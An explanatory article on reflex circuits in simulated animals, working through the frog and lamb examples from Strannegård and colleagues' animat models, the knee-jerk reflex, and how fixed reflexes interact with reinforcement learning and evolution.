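# Reflex circuits in simulated agents: how fixed responses save time and prevent fatal exploration

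## Reflexes, learning and the cost of trial and error

A reflex is a fixed link from a stimulus to an action that the animal's learning does not change. Newborn animals have many reflexes, and so do some artificial animals, the simulated creatures and robots that researchers build to study behaviour. Many of these artificial animals also learn by trying actions and repeating those that brought food or water. This lets them adapt to surroundings their designer never saw, but it takes time and involves mistakes, some of them fatal. A reflex circuit can supply the few responses that are too slow or dangerous to learn by trial and error.

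A positive reflex makes an action happen, as when a doctor taps below the knee and the leg kicks. A negative reflex prevents an action. An example is the diving reflex, which stops breathing when the face goes under water.

In *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems*, Strannegård, Xu and colleagues (2020) formally define a reflex for an animat, an artificial animal that must meet its own needs to survive. Its sensors and motors are each either on or off. A pattern is a set of sensors that are on together, or a sequence of such sets, and an action is defined the same way for motors. A reflex is a pair (*p*, *a*) of a pattern and an action. If *p* is active at some tick (one time step of the simulation), *a* starts at that tick. For example, the pair (red, left) would make a robot fish move its left fin whenever it saw red.

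A definition of this form covers only positive reflexes. The model cannot block an action, because pairing a pattern with the empty action neither adds nor cancels movement. A year later, *The Ecosystem Path to AGI* (Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues, 2021) described animats with a fixed network that can force, permit or block each action. Its examples of actions worth blocking in a newborn lamb are eating lethal objects, inhaling liquid and jumping from high cliffs.

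### A frog that learns to eat

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The 2020 paper includes a frog animat that is simple enough to show all the parts.

The frog lives on an endless row of cells. Green cells hold edible insects and blue cells hold shallow water. The frog automatically jumps one cell forward at every tick, so it never has to find its way. It has two sensors, for green and for blue, two actions, eat and drink, and two needs, energy and water, each a number between 0 and 1. Eating on a green cell raises energy, drinking on a blue cell raises water, and metabolism drains a little of both at every tick. If either number reaches 0, the frog dies. It starts with no reflexes.

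The reward is the change in a need since the previous tick. If *i*(*h*, *t*) is the level of need *h* at tick *t*, then

*r*(*h*, *t*) = *i*(*h*, *t*) − *i*(*h*, *t* − 1).

A meal therefore brings a positive reward for energy. Drinking on a green cell brings a slightly negative one, because metabolism uses some energy and the frog gains none. The frog has no teacher to tell it that eating would have been right, so it has to try eating to find out.

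What it learns goes into a table of estimates, one for each combination of need, pattern and action, and all of them start at zero. After each action the frog corrects the estimate it has just put to the test:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + *η* × best next estimate − old estimate).

Here *α* is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and *η* is the discount rate, which sets how much weight prospects at the next tick get. Suppose *α* is 0.5, all estimates start at zero, and the first insect raises energy by 0.1. The estimated value of eating on green then rises from 0 to 0.05, and further meals raise it more.

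An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For each action, the frog's policy adds the estimated gain to the current level of each need. It scores the action by the lower of the resulting levels, then picks the action with the highest score. A thirsty frog with a full stomach will therefore tend to drink, which is sensible because the frog dies as soon as any one need reaches zero.

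The policy also has the frog ignore its estimates with a set probability and pick an action at random. This is exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Without any exploration, a learner can settle for the first action that works and never find a better one. Strannegård and colleagues report that within a few ticks the frog's estimates had the right signs, positive for eating on green and drinking on blue, and negative for the reverse.

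Trial and error worked so well here because the frog has only two actions to choose from, it feels the result at once, and an error wastes roughly one tick's worth of metabolism. Few newborn animals learn under such favorable conditions.

### Three ways to build the same animal

The same paper describes an animat with the frog's sensors, actions and needs, but with two reflexes: green triggers eating and blue triggers drinking. This animat needs no learning and eats correctly on the first green cell it meets. Reflex-only animats have a long history, and Strannegård and colleagues include algorithms that imitate ant colonies and swarms in this tradition. They suggest that such models may be adequate for animals like the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system stays essentially the same through life. Individual reflex agents cannot improve, but a population of them can, because evolution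 can alter the reflexes from one generation to the next.

The weakness of fixed reflexes appears in a second, less tidy frog world, where some cells are turquoise and contain toxic insects. Turquoise switches on both the green and the blue sensor. The learning frog eats one of the insects, vomits, and loses energy and water. Because this outcome is much worse than the frog's estimates predicted, it stores turquoise as a new pattern with a bad value. An animat with the two reflexes could not learn this and, by the model's definitions, would eat and drink at every turquoise cell for as long as it lived.

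An agent that only learns avoids that problem but is clumsy at first. Its designers still built in some structure by choosing the frog's sensors and list of actions, and by deciding that energy and water should count as reward.

The third design has both reflexes and learning, so its success depends largely on what happens when they conflict. In the 2020 model, an action starts if a reflex, the policy or both call for it. Two opposed motors can therefore fire together, as in a cramp. A frog with the green reflex could learn that turquoise insects are toxic and still go on eating them, because its policy cannot cancel the reflex. In the 2021 model, a reflex can also cancel an action the policy has chosen, but the policy still cannot cancel a reflex. Combining the two designs is therefore worthwhile only when the reflexes are right in every situation that triggers them.

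### Too slow to learn, or too dangerous

Why build in reflexes at all, then? Strannegård and colleagues give two reasons, each with an example.

Some things take too long to learn. Human babies have rooting and sucking reflexes that help them feed at the breast. A baby without these reflexes would lose valuable time discovering how to take in milk by trial and error. The frog picks the right action half the time by chance. But suppose a newborn has ten possible actions and gets milk only after taking three particular ones in the right order. Choosing at random, it would succeed on average once in a thousand attempts, and until the first success it would have no reward to learn from while its reserves ran down.

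Other behaviors, such as avoiding snakes, are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. Trial and error corrects an estimate after the consequences arrive. The frog could learn from the toxic insect because it survived the encounter. If the first mistake is fatal, the learner has no later choices for a correction to guide.

The danger of fatal exploration is a stronger argument for reflexes than the slowness of learning. A larger store of energy at birth, a parent that helps or a better way of exploring would each make slow learning less of a problem and so weaken the case for a reflex. Allowing more time for learning does not solve the problem of lethal danger, because each additional trial is another chance to die.

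The argument from danger has a gap because it assumes that the animal gets no signal before it is injured. The 2021 paper also simulates deer and wolves, and the deer's reward depends partly on the smell of wolf. Such a deer can receive a punishment while the wolf is still some way off, and can learn to keep its distance without being bitten. The smell's effect on reward is built in, but the deer learns which actions to take. Avoidance of snakes could work this way just as easily as by reflex. The case for a reflex is strongest where the danger gives no warning, or where the warning comes too late for anything but an immediate response.

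Both examples are tentative reasons for a design: reflexes "might play a key role" where learning is slow. None of the five example ecosystems in the 2020 paper compares animats with and without reflexes.

The claim that reflexes save time is also ambiguous. It can mean that the animal reacts sooner. The knee-jerk is fast because its signal takes a short route from sensory nerve to motor nerve, without passing through the brain. The claim can also mean that the animal needs fewer trials before it behaves well. A baby's sucking reflex saves time in this second way, and would do so even if each suck were slow to begin.

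Simulations tend to hide the difference between saving reaction time and saving trials. In both Strannegård models, the reflexes and the policy read the same sensors and act within the same tick, so a reflex reduces the number of trials but not the reaction time. In a physical robot, a reflex can also save reaction time, because time passes while a slow program works out what to do.

### An old debate and a disputed word

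The word "animat" comes from Stewart W. Wilson, then at the Rowland Institute for Science. In a 1991 paper, "The Animat Path to AI", he proposed studying intelligence by simulating whole artificial animals in steadily more difficult environments. He complained that artificial intelligence research imitated isolated human skills, often advanced ones, and overlooked that real creatures live among sensations and have needs to satisfy. The paper appeared in *From Animals to Animats*, the proceedings of a 1990 conference in Paris. In the preface, Meyer and Wilson list "learning vs. reflexes" among the subjects of lively debate there. Lashon Booker, another contributor, objected that most computational models of adaptive behaviour ignored innate structure and treated outside reinforcement as the main, if not the only, influence on learning. Nearly thirty years later, Strannegård and colleagues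 still described models that combine evolution with learning as relatively rare.

Physiologists do not agree on what a reflex is. Some call a movement voluntary if the person can consciously choose it or hold it back, and a reflex if it is automatic and hard to suppress. Others think consciousness is too vague to separate the two. They regard all behaviour as a response to sensory input, whether recent or long past, and call it a reflex when the path from input to movement is short and simple enough to trace. On that view, more behaviour will count as reflex as neuroscience advances.

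Even the simplest human reflexes vary in strength with what the body is doing, and training can strengthen or weaken them. This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between reflexes and learned responses. If a reflex has to be a link that learning never changes, humans probably have none.

Simulated agents avoid this difficulty because their designer knows exactly which connections learning can alter. The strict definition is therefore workable for them, though not for a living spinal cord. However, an animat's reflex is more clearly separated from learning than any reflex in an animal, so a result about one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

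Four questions apply to every circuit of this kind. The first is whether it fixes an action, a prohibition, or only a reward. The second is who or what fixed it. A programmer who writes in a reflex against poison already knows what is poisonous, whereas simulated evolution has to find out through the deaths of earlier animats. The third is what the circuit overrides when it conflicts with what the agent has learned. The fourth is what harm it does when the stimulus turns up in the wrong place, as it would for a frog that has to eat whatever is green.

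## The knee-jerk reflex: a direct link from stimulus to action

The knee-jerk has one of the shortest circuits of any human reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon just below the kneecap, the tap slightly stretches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Sensors in the muscle, called muscle spindles, detect the stretch and send impulses along nerve fibers to the lower part of the spinal cord. Some of these fibers connect directly to the motor neurons that run back to the same muscle, so the signal crosses only one synapse (a junction between nerve cells). The quadriceps contracts and the leg kicks. As the muscle shortens, the spindles become less active and the contraction dies away.

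The sensory fibers also excite small neurons in the spinal cord that inhibit the motor neurons of the hamstrings, the muscles at the back of the thigh that bend the knee. If the hamstrings contracted too, they would work against the kick. The knee-jerk is therefore both a positive reflex, which makes the quadriceps contract, and a negative one, which keeps the hamstrings relaxed. The circuit helps people stay upright, because a knee that starts to give way stretches the quadriceps just as the tap does.

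The knee-jerk reflex does not require the brain. In 2020, Strannegård and colleagues correctly described a pathway that bypasses it. In 2021, they listed the knee reflex and the diving reflex among those that the brain stem controls, which is wrong for the knee reflex. The error does not affect the simulations, because neither model assigns its reflexes to a part of the nervous system.

### How much time the short route saves

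Khatun, Kristinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing neuromuscular system via patellar tendon reflex analysis using EMG*, timed the knee-jerk in 40 healthy adults. A sensor in the hammer registered the moment of impact, and electrodes on the thigh recorded the muscle's electrical activity. The participants wore blindfolds so that they could not anticipate the blow.

Škarabot, Folland and colleagues (2022), in *Startling stimuli increase maximal motor unit discharge rate*, studied a voluntary movement of the same muscle group. They asked 22 men to straighten the knee against a fixed brace, as fast and as hard as they could, whenever a light came on. In some trials the light came with a tone, and in others with a startlingly loud one. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, used a more common test, in which 1,469 adults clicked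 a mouse button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen.

| Response | Trigger | Average delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-jerk, people under 30 | Tendon tap | 17.7 ms | Khatun and colleagues |
| Knee-jerk, people over 50 | Tendon tap | 20.9 ms | Khatun and colleagues |
| Voluntary knee extension | Light and very loud tone | 154 ms | Škarabot and colleagues |
| Voluntary knee extension | Light and ordinary tone | 187 ms | Škarabot and colleagues |
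| Voluntary knee extension | Light alone | 269 ms | Škarabot and colleagues |
| Voluntary mouse click | Image on a screen | 213 ms | Woods and colleagues |

The knee delays are measured from the trigger to the first electrical activity in the thigh, while the mouse delay is measured to the click and corrected for slow hardware.

On these figures, the knee-jerk starts about 15 times sooner than a voluntary kick in response to a light. This comparison overstates the reflex's advantage, because the two responses start from different senses. Adding an ordinary tone to the light made the voluntary kick some 80 milliseconds faster. Measurements on the arm allow a fairer comparison, between reflex and voluntary responses to the same kind of stimulus. *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* reports that a sudden stretch of an arm muscle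 produces a reflex after about 20 milliseconds, while the fastest voluntary responses to stimuli of this type take 90 to 100, so the reflex is about five times faster.

The arm also contracts involuntarily a second time, 50 to 60 milliseconds after the stretch begins, and the signal for this contraction appears to pass through the motor area of the brain. A response can therefore be automatic even when its signal doesn't take the shortest route.

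*Biceps femoris late latency responses and the “notching sign” in spasticity* reports that in the knee-jerk of healthy volunteers, the muscle became active after about 18 milliseconds, but the leg did not start to move until about 51. Most of the delay comes after the signal reaches the muscle, while the muscle builds up force. A voluntary kick has this same delay, so the reflex saves time only in the nervous system.

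### The circuit as a pair

The 2020 animat model would represent the knee-jerk reflex as the pair (tendon stretch, contract quadriceps), with no neurons between the two and no variation in the strength of the response.

Both the stimulus and the action can extend over time. One of the paper's examples links the pattern "blue, then green" to moving both fins. A robot fish with this reflex would respond to green only if it had seen blue one tick earlier. An action can be a list of movements for successive ticks, and the model has no way to stop it once it has started.

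The animat that eats on green and drinks on blue by reflex can do two things at once, because its reflexes and its policy can each start actions. On a green cell, the reflex starts eating. In the same tick, the policy must also pick either eating or drinking. If it picks eating, the animat just eats. If it picks drinking, the animat does both, because the reflex ensures the right action but cannot block a wrong one from the policy.

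This also creates a problem for learning. After each tick the animat updates its estimate for the action it performed, but Strannegård and colleagues do not specify which action that is when the reflex and the policy have started different ones. If the animat updates its estimate for the policy's choice, then one that ate by reflex while its policy chose to drink would credit the meal to drinking. It could come to value drinking on green cells, and the mistake would stay hidden because the reflex would feed it every time. A designer who adds reflexes to a learner has to decide whether to credit the action the policy chose or the one the reflex triggered.

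The knee-jerk reflex inhibits the hamstrings, which prevents opposed muscles from working against each other. The 2020 model deliberately omits this kind of inhibition, which is why it gets cramps. Strannegård and colleagues argue that a model needs no negative motor commands, because an instruction to activate one motor and not another has the same effect as an instruction to activate the first. They add that if every neuron in a brain had a partner that fired exactly when it did not, half of all neurons would be firing at any moment, which would use a lot of energy.

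The first argument works only if a single source gives all the commands. Once a reflex and a policy can each activate motors, "extend the leg" and "extend the leg and do not bend it" are different instructions, because the policy may be bending the leg at the same time. The energy argument does not rule out inhibition either, because the inhibitory neurons in the knee circuit fire when the quadriceps stretches and need not fire whenever the hamstrings are idle.

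Simple stimulus-action pairs can still produce complicated behavior when the animat can change its surroundings. Strannegård and colleagues show how to build a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, from one animat that has only reflexes. The animat moves along a row of cells that serve as its memory, and each reflex responds to the symbols in one cell by writing new symbols in the next. Someone still has to find the right set of reflexes to produce such behavior.

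### A mutation rule that forgets

In the 2020 model, evolution performs that task. Mutation randomly alters each parent's set of reflexes, and crossover then mixes the two altered sets to form the offspring's.

The mutation rule considers every pair that the parent's patterns and actions allow. Let *N* be the number of possible pairs and *R* the number that the parent has as reflexes. The rule first computes

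*m* = *R* / *N*,

with a small adjustment if the parent has no reflexes or has all of them. It then goes through the pairs one by one. If the parent has the reflex, the rule deletes it with probability 1 − *m*. If the parent lacks the reflex, the rule adds it with probability *m*.

Under the rule as printed, a reflex that the parent had survives with probability 1 − (1 − *m*) = *m*, and a reflex that the parent lacked also appears with probability *m*. Every possible reflex is therefore equally likely, whether or not the parent had it.

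The animat with two patterns and two actions has four possible reflexes: eat on green, drink on green, eat on blue and drink on blue. If the parent has the two useful ones, eat on green and drink on blue, *m* is 2/4, so mutation gives the offspring each of the four reflexes with probability 1/2. The offspring has two reflexes on average, as the parent did. But all 16 combinations are equally likely, so the parent's own set and its exact reverse, drink on green and eat on blue, each have a 1 in 16 chance.

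Crossover cannot repair this, because the altered sets it combines no longer depend on which reflexes the parents had. It keeps any reflex that appears in both sets and half of those that appear in only one. Even if both parents had the same two useful reflexes, their offspring would have each of the four reflexes with probability 1/2. Natural selection works only if offspring resemble their parents. Under this rule, it could favor animats with many reflexes or with few, but it could not preserve a particular reflex that had saved a parent's life.

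This is probably an oversight. The paper's rule for mutating patterns has adjustable rates, which can be set low to keep most of a parent's patterns intact, but the rule for reflexes has no such rate. Adding a rate *µ* would solve the problem. The rule would then delete a reflex with probability *µ*(1 − *m*) and add one with probability *µm*. The average number of reflexes would still be the same in parent and offspring, and with *µ* at 0.01 each useful reflex in the example would survive mutation 99.5 percent of the time. The printed rule is the special case in which *µ* equals 1. The code that Strannegård and colleagues released for versions of the model may handle this differently.

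The flaw affects the paper's argument that learning needs help from evolution. In the paper's example, an imaginary barnacle sits on a rock while green and red objects drift past. It can eat or stay idle, and eating a red object is fatal. A barnacle that relies on learning will sooner or later try one. Strannegård and colleagues suggest that mutation might eventually produce barnacles with reflexes to eat when they see green and stay idle when they see red, and that these barnacles might live forever.

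The barnacle also has two patterns and two actions, so under the printed rule only one in 16 offspring of such parents would have the same two reflexes. The idle reflex would not protect even those that had it, because idling does not cancel other actions. A barnacle whose policy chose to eat would still eat. If a barnacle explores 10 percent of the time, choosing at random between its two actions, it has a 5 percent chance of eating each red object it meets, even if it eats them only when exploring. Its chance of surviving a hundred red objects is then about 0.6 percent. A barnacle that never explored might do better, but not because of the idle reflex.

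The barnacle is a thought experiment, and the paper's simulations do not test the idea. The frog lives alone in all three of its worlds, so it never reproduces. The sheep and wolves do reproduce, but the published results cover only population sizes and individual learning curves, not reflexes. If the printed rule had applied to the sheep, reflexes should have appeared. Three color patterns and seven actions make 21 possible reflexes, and a lamb whose parents had none would on average be born with one, picked at random, such as walking left on every patch of sand.

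### How fixed real reflexes are

In 2021, Strannegård and colleagues wrote that reflexes are critical to many animals, citing a 1988 review by Stein and Capaday on how human reflexes change with the task.

The strength of a reflex can change within a single step. The soleus, a calf muscle, has a stretch reflex much like that of the quadriceps, and researchers can trigger its electrical counterpart by stimulating a nerve in the leg. *Modulation of soleus stretch reflexes during walking* reports that in a healthy participant, the response was strong in the middle of a step, when the foot was on the ground and the muscle was helping to support the body. It was weakest as the leg swung forward, when a contraction could have caused a trip. In a participant with a partial spinal cord injury, the link from stretch to contraction was also intact, but the response stayed large during the swing.

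Posture also affects stretch reflexes. *The neuromechanics of the soleus for fall prevention in aging* describes how they weaken when a person stands up from a chair and often strengthen when the person is at risk of falling. Trained dancers and gymnasts often suppress these reflexes while standing, so a stronger reflex is not always better.

A designer could reproduce part of this in the 2020 model by making patterns more specific. A reflex with the pattern "stretch and foot on the ground" would not fire during the swing, although it could not grow gradually weaker. The pattern and its action would stay fixed, and the behavior would change with the situation.

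People can learn to strengthen or weaken the soleus reflex through operant conditioning (learning from reward), much as the frog learned to eat. *Operant conditioning of the soleus H-reflex* distinguishes an effect that lasts only during the training session from one that develops more slowly, persists outside the session, and appears to reflect changes in the spinal cord. In rats and people with partial spinal cord injuries, this training can improve walking. A strict division between a fixed reflex network and a trainable policy would exclude this kind of recovery.

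Reflexes may also need experience to form. *Self-organization of reflexive behavior from spontaneous motor activity* (Marques, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a simulated pair of legs. Each leg had a hip joint with one muscle to swing it forward and one to swing it back, with sensors for each muscle's length and force. Every connection from a sensor to a muscle started with a strength of zero. The program then made the muscles twitch one at a time, in random order, for one second each. Fetuses and sleeping infants of many mammals make similar twitches.

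After the twitches, the program set the strength of each connection by comparing what the muscle did with how the sensor reading changed:

strength(*i*, *j*) = −*c* × sum over time of [signal to muscle *i* × rate of change of sensor *j*],

where *c* is a positive scaling factor. The minus sign does the essential work. When a muscle twitches it gets shorter, so its length reading falls, the sum is negative and the connection comes out positive. From then on, a stretch of that muscle makes it contract. The opposing muscle gets longer during the same twitch, which produces a negative connection, so a stretch of one muscle inhibits the other. These are the two parts of the knee-jerk circuit, and nobody had wired in either of them.

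When Marques and colleagues then pulled on a leg from outside, the stretched muscle contracted and its opponent received an inhibitory signal. The method also worked with twice as many muscles, and with delayed sensors as long as the delay was shorter than the twitch. But when outside forces disturbed the legs during the twitching phase with a probability above 10 percent at each time step, the program began to produce false connections, some of them from sensors in one leg to muscles in the other. Marques and colleagues suggest that the womb may help reflexes form by keeping such disturbances away.

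The simulation shows that twitches can be enough to build this circuit, but it does not show that human fetuses build it this way. Marques and colleagues call their model overly simplified. For instance, its connections can switch between exciting and inhibiting, which biological connections cannot do. Human development does offer some support. They cite a 1993 study by Myklebust and Gottlieb, which reported that the stretch sensors of newborns excite both the stretched muscle and its opponent. A newborn's stretch reflex thus involves something like the cramp that the 2020 model allows, until the connections to the opponent disappear later in development.

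This could give simulated agents reflexes without writing them by hand or evolving them through many generations of deaths. An agent could twitch in a safe setting, form its connections and then keep them fixed for life. The method suits reflexes that depend on the mechanics of the body, since the agent can discover those by moving. It would not help with poison or snakes, because twitching does not reveal which objects are deadly.

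### When a reflex saves reaction time

The knee-jerk reflex has no speed advantage in the 2020 model because the simulation pauses at every tick until the policy has selected an action. Even a policy that took an hour to compute would react as fast as a reflex in simulated time.

Suppose the frog's policy needed one full tick to reach a decision, while a reflex still acted immediately. By the time a frog without reflexes saw an insect and decided to eat, it would have jumped to the next cell. If green and blue cells came in random order, half its decisions would be wrong, however much it learned. A frog with the two reflexes would eat and drink on the right cells from the start.

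If the cells strictly alternated, the frog could learn to make up for the delay. It would choose to eat whenever it saw blue, because it would be on green by the time it acted. A fast reflex is therefore most useful when events are hard to predict, since an agent that can predict them can compensate for slow decisions by starting early.

The size of the delay matters as well. If an agent has a time *T* to respond, a reflex takes *d*ᵣ and the policy takes *d*ₚ, the reflex's speed makes a difference only when

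*d*ᵣ ≤ *T* < *d*ₚ.

A robot rolling at one meter per second that detects a glass door 10 centimeters ahead has 100 milliseconds before impact. If its policy takes 200 milliseconds, the robot hits the door before it starts braking. A reflex that takes 10 milliseconds starts braking after one centimeter. With a policy that takes 20 milliseconds, the robot would have eight centimeters left to brake, and the reflex would add only one more. Faster computers therefore weaken this argument for reflexes, but they don't reduce the number of mistakes a learner needs to make.

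The human startle response suggests a compromise between the two. In the experiment by Škarabot and colleagues, the men reacted 33 milliseconds sooner to the very loud tone than to the ordinary one. Researchers do not fully understand why, but a leading explanation is that the sound triggers an already planned movement through older parts of the brain below the cortex. Similarly, an agent's policy could decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, and a fixed circuit could carry out that plan as soon as the alarm sounded. The agent could then change its response through learning and still react quickly, if it had foreseen the situation. The men could prepare because they had been told what to do and heard a warning about ten seconds before each light.

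## The newborn lamb: sucking milk and not inhaling liquid

The knee-jerk circuit makes one muscle contract and keeps the opposing muscle relaxed. The 2020 animat model could reproduce only the contraction. A year later, Strannegård and colleagues published a design that can also stop an action and illustrated it with a newborn lamb. One reflex makes the lamb suck, and another keeps it from inhaling liquid.

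The lamb is a worked example and does not appear in the paper's three simulations, which feature deer and wolves, small marine crustaceans, and goats. But the rule that turns the lamb's reflexes and choices into actions is short enough to work through by hand, and it has consequences that the paper does not discuss.

### Three networks, one of which learns

The lamb is simulated in Ecotwin, an ecosystem simulator that runs on the Unity game engine. Each Ecotwin animal has sensors, actions and three networks. The reflex network receives the sensor readings and blocks, permits or forces each action. The policy network receives the same readings and chooses one action per tick. The happiness network turns the readings into a single number, the animal's happiness.

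Only the policy network learns during the animal's life. The reflex and happiness networks evolve across generations. A designer can write these two by hand as code, and can also leave a network empty. An animal with an empty policy network acts by reflex alone, and one with an empty reflex network has to learn everything it does. Experimenters can therefore compare these designs in one simulator, as Strannegård and colleagues did with goats.

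As with the frog, the reward is a change since the previous tick, here the change in happiness:

reward(*t*) = happiness(*t*) − happiness(*t* − 1).

The lamb's happiness depends on the glucose and oxygen in its blood, so feeding and breathing bring rewards. The 2021 paper gives no formula for this lamb. Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Tool for Exploring How Economic Activities Impact Local Ecosystems*, do give one for the hares and foxes in a later version of Ecotwin, where they call the quantity utility:

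utility = log(1 + glucose) + log(1 + hydration).

The logarithm makes food worth more to a hungry animal. A patch of grass adds 1 to a hare's glucose. With natural logarithms, a hare that goes from 2 to 3 gets a reward of about 0.29, while one that goes from 4 to 5 gets about 0.18.

The reward is the change in happiness, not its level, because otherwise a well-fed animal would receive a reward for anything it did, even walking up to a fox. Apart from the discount on later rewards, an animal's total reward over any period is its happiness at the end minus its happiness at the start. It therefore gains no reward overall by going hungry and then eating until it is as happy as before.

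The happiness network can also contain an inborn preference. Strannegård and colleagues suggest adding the smell of sheep as an input, so that the lamb gets a reward for approaching the flock. They call this a hardwired social instinct, but it affects only the reward, like the smell of wolf for the deer.

Such an addition needs care, because a lamb that got as much happiness from company as from milk might stay with the flock and starve. In *A Generic Model of Motivation in Artificial Animals Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a student thesis from the same research project, Kleve and Ferrari (2022) built happiness functions that give vital needs priority over sensory ones. They report that earlier models, which could not adjust the importance of different needs, failed in environments where the animals eventually die.

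### Two connections

The lamb has touch sensors in two places, smell sensors in several places, and sensors for the glucose and oxygen in its blood. The reflex network could connect any of these sensors to any action, but only two connections have nonzero weights. One has a weight of +1 and makes the lamb suck, and the other has a weight of −1 and stops the lamb from inhaling liquid. The most plausible inputs are the two touch sensors, one in the mouth to detect the teat and one near the nostrils to detect liquid.

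The policy has to learn the rest. Strannegård and colleagues expect that it might learn to breathe when oxygen is low and to walk toward the strongest smell of milk when glucose is low. They write in their introduction that real lambs are drawn to the smell of milk by instinct, but the model lamb has to learn this attraction. The sucking reflex helps only once the lamb has the teat in its mouth.

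Even so, a reflex for the last step can save a lot of time. The newborn in the earlier example needed three lucky choices in a row and succeeded once in a thousand attempts. If the third action is a reflex, the newborn needs only two lucky choices and succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

It is stranger that the model lamb must learn to breathe. Real lambs breathe automatically, but the model lamb has no reflex that makes it inhale. Its policy also chooses only one action per tick, so it doesn't breathe on any tick when it chooses to walk. Reflexes are supposed to spare a newborn from learning such vital actions by trial and error, and the lamb has less time to discover breathing than to find milk. A designer who took the example literally would probably add a third connection that makes the lamb inhale whenever its face is dry.

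### Block, permit or force

At each tick, the reflex network gives every action a value of −1 (block), 0 (permit) or 1 (force). The policy network gives a 1 to the action it has chosen and a 0 to all the others. The program adds the two values for each action and carries out every action whose sum is greater than zero. There are six possible combinations:

| Reflex network | Policy network | Sum | Does the action happen? |
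|---|---|---|---|
| Block (−1) | Not chosen (0) | −1 | No |
| Block (−1) | Chosen (1) | 0 | No |
| Permit (0) | Not chosen (0) | 0 | No |
| Permit (0) | Chosen (1) | 1 | Yes |
| Force (1) | Not chosen (0) | 1 | Yes |
| Force (1) | Chosen (1) | 2 | Yes |

The policy's choice makes a difference only when the reflex network permits the action.

Suppose the lamb has three actions, listed in the order suck, inhale, walk. It has the teat in its mouth, and its policy chooses to walk:

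(1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1).

The lamb sucks and walks in the same tick. Later it stumbles into a stream, its face goes under, and its policy chooses to inhale:

(0, −1, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0).

The lamb does nothing. Strannegård and colleagues say a decision can consist of no action, one action or many. The further consequences below are inferences from their rule.

The policy cannot override a reflex that blocks or forces an action. It contributes a 1 for its chosen action, whether it rates that action slightly above the others or has learned from a thousand experiences that no other action works.

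A forced action is added to the action the lamb chooses and does not replace it. The lamb can therefore suck and walk at the same time, and a few steps would pull the teat out of its mouth. The solution, as in the knee-jerk circuit, is to add a second, inhibitory connection, which here blocks walking when the teat is in the mouth. The reflex output becomes (1, 0, −1), and the lamb sucks without walking away.

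When an action is blocked, the program does not replace it with another. The policy chooses without information about the block, so if inhaling is its first choice and walking its second, the lamb still stands motionless for that tick. Losing one tick hardly matters if the policy would choose differently at the next, but it matters more if the policy keeps making the same choice. Standard reinforcement learning programs usually avoid this problem by removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses.

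Two reflexes can cancel each other if they control the same action. This cannot happen to the lamb, whose two connections lead to different actions. But suppose a designer added a connection that forces inhaling when oxygen is low, to prevent suffocation. If the reflex network adds up its inputs, then when the lamb is under water and low on oxygen, the new +1 and the old −1 that blocks inhaling make 0, which means "permit". The policy would choose to inhale, and the lamb would fill its lungs with water. To keep inhaling blocked, the designer would have to give the old connection a stronger negative weight, such as −2, and treat any negative total as −1.

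The weights also matter if reflexes evolve. Strannegård and colleagues mention that a hand-written reflex network can be turned into a neural network, so that mutations make small random changes to its connections. If a mutation changed the weight of the block from −1 to −0.9 and the network did not round this value, the sum would be 0.1 when the policy chose to inhale, and the lamb would inhale. The sucking reflex would still work after a change of the same size, because 0.9 is greater than zero. A connection that drifted from 0 to 0.01 would create a new reflex that forced its action whenever the sensor was fully active. The paper's rule allows only −1, 0 and 1 as outputs, so a mutated network would need a final step that rounds its outputs. Small mutations would then have no effect until a weight passed the halfway point between two allowed values.

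### A lamb under water

The block has its most serious consequence when the lamb is in the stream. It depends on whether there is liquid at the lamb's face, not on how much oxygen the lamb has left, so the reflex network keeps blocking inhalation while the lamb's face is under water and its blood oxygen falls. If the policy has learned to breathe when oxygen is low, it will repeatedly choose to inhale, and the lamb will do nothing each time.

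The lamb can escape by walking, which the reflex network permits. But it will walk only if its policy has learned to respond differently to low oxygen when its face is wet than when it is dry, or if it happens to try walking at random. The reflex gives the lamb more time but doesn't make it walk. A positive reflex that made it raise its head whenever its face was wet would help more, because it would remove the danger.

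Training can also keep a simulated animal out of the water, without a reflex. In the 2023 version of Ecotwin, hares and foxes die if they move into the sea, and a policy network alone chooses their actions. All the hares share one network, which Strannegård and colleagues trained in five stages of 100 episodes each. An episode ended early if the animal died. A hare that drowned could not learn any more, but its death could still change the network that later hares used. *Agent-based ecosystem modeling with deep reinforcement learning* (Strannegård, Palka and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Ecotwin-style model that also generates behavior "without hand-coded decision rules", in this case for wolves and chamois. The newborn lamb has a harder problem because it has to survive its own first mistakes.

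### How soon real lambs suck

A real lamb has to stand up, find the udder and suck. *Improving neonatal survival in small ruminants* (Dwyer, Conington and colleagues, 2015) describes how the lamb moves along the ewe's body to the udder through a series of "reflex and coordinated responses". The ewe can help by standing still, but she cannot make the lamb suck.

Even with inborn responses, a newborn lamb takes time to start sucking. *Maternal Supplementation with Dietary Betaine during Gestation to Improve Twin Lamb Survival* reports averages of 51 and 90 minutes from birth to the first suck in two groups of lambs.

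A lamb is born with limited energy reserves, as Nowak and Poindron (2006) point out in *From birth to colostrum*, and it needs colostrum, the ewe's first milk, soon after birth. Colostrum provides antibodies, which do not pass through a sheep's placenta, and fuel for keeping warm. According to Dwyer and colleagues, a lamb that sucks late may use up its energy reserves within six hours of birth. To avoid hypothermia, a lamb needs 50 milliliters of colostrum per kilogram of body weight in its first 18 hours at 18 to 26°C, and 280 milliliters per kilogram at 0 to 10°C.

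Suppose a lamb searching at random could make a thousand attempts in six hours, or one every 22 seconds. With a success rate of one in a thousand, it would have a 37 percent chance of finding no milk in that time. If a sucking reflex handled the last step and raised the success rate to one in a hundred, that chance would fall to about 1 in 23,000. Real lambs do not search at random, so these numbers illustrate how much a reflex could help but do not estimate lamb mortality.

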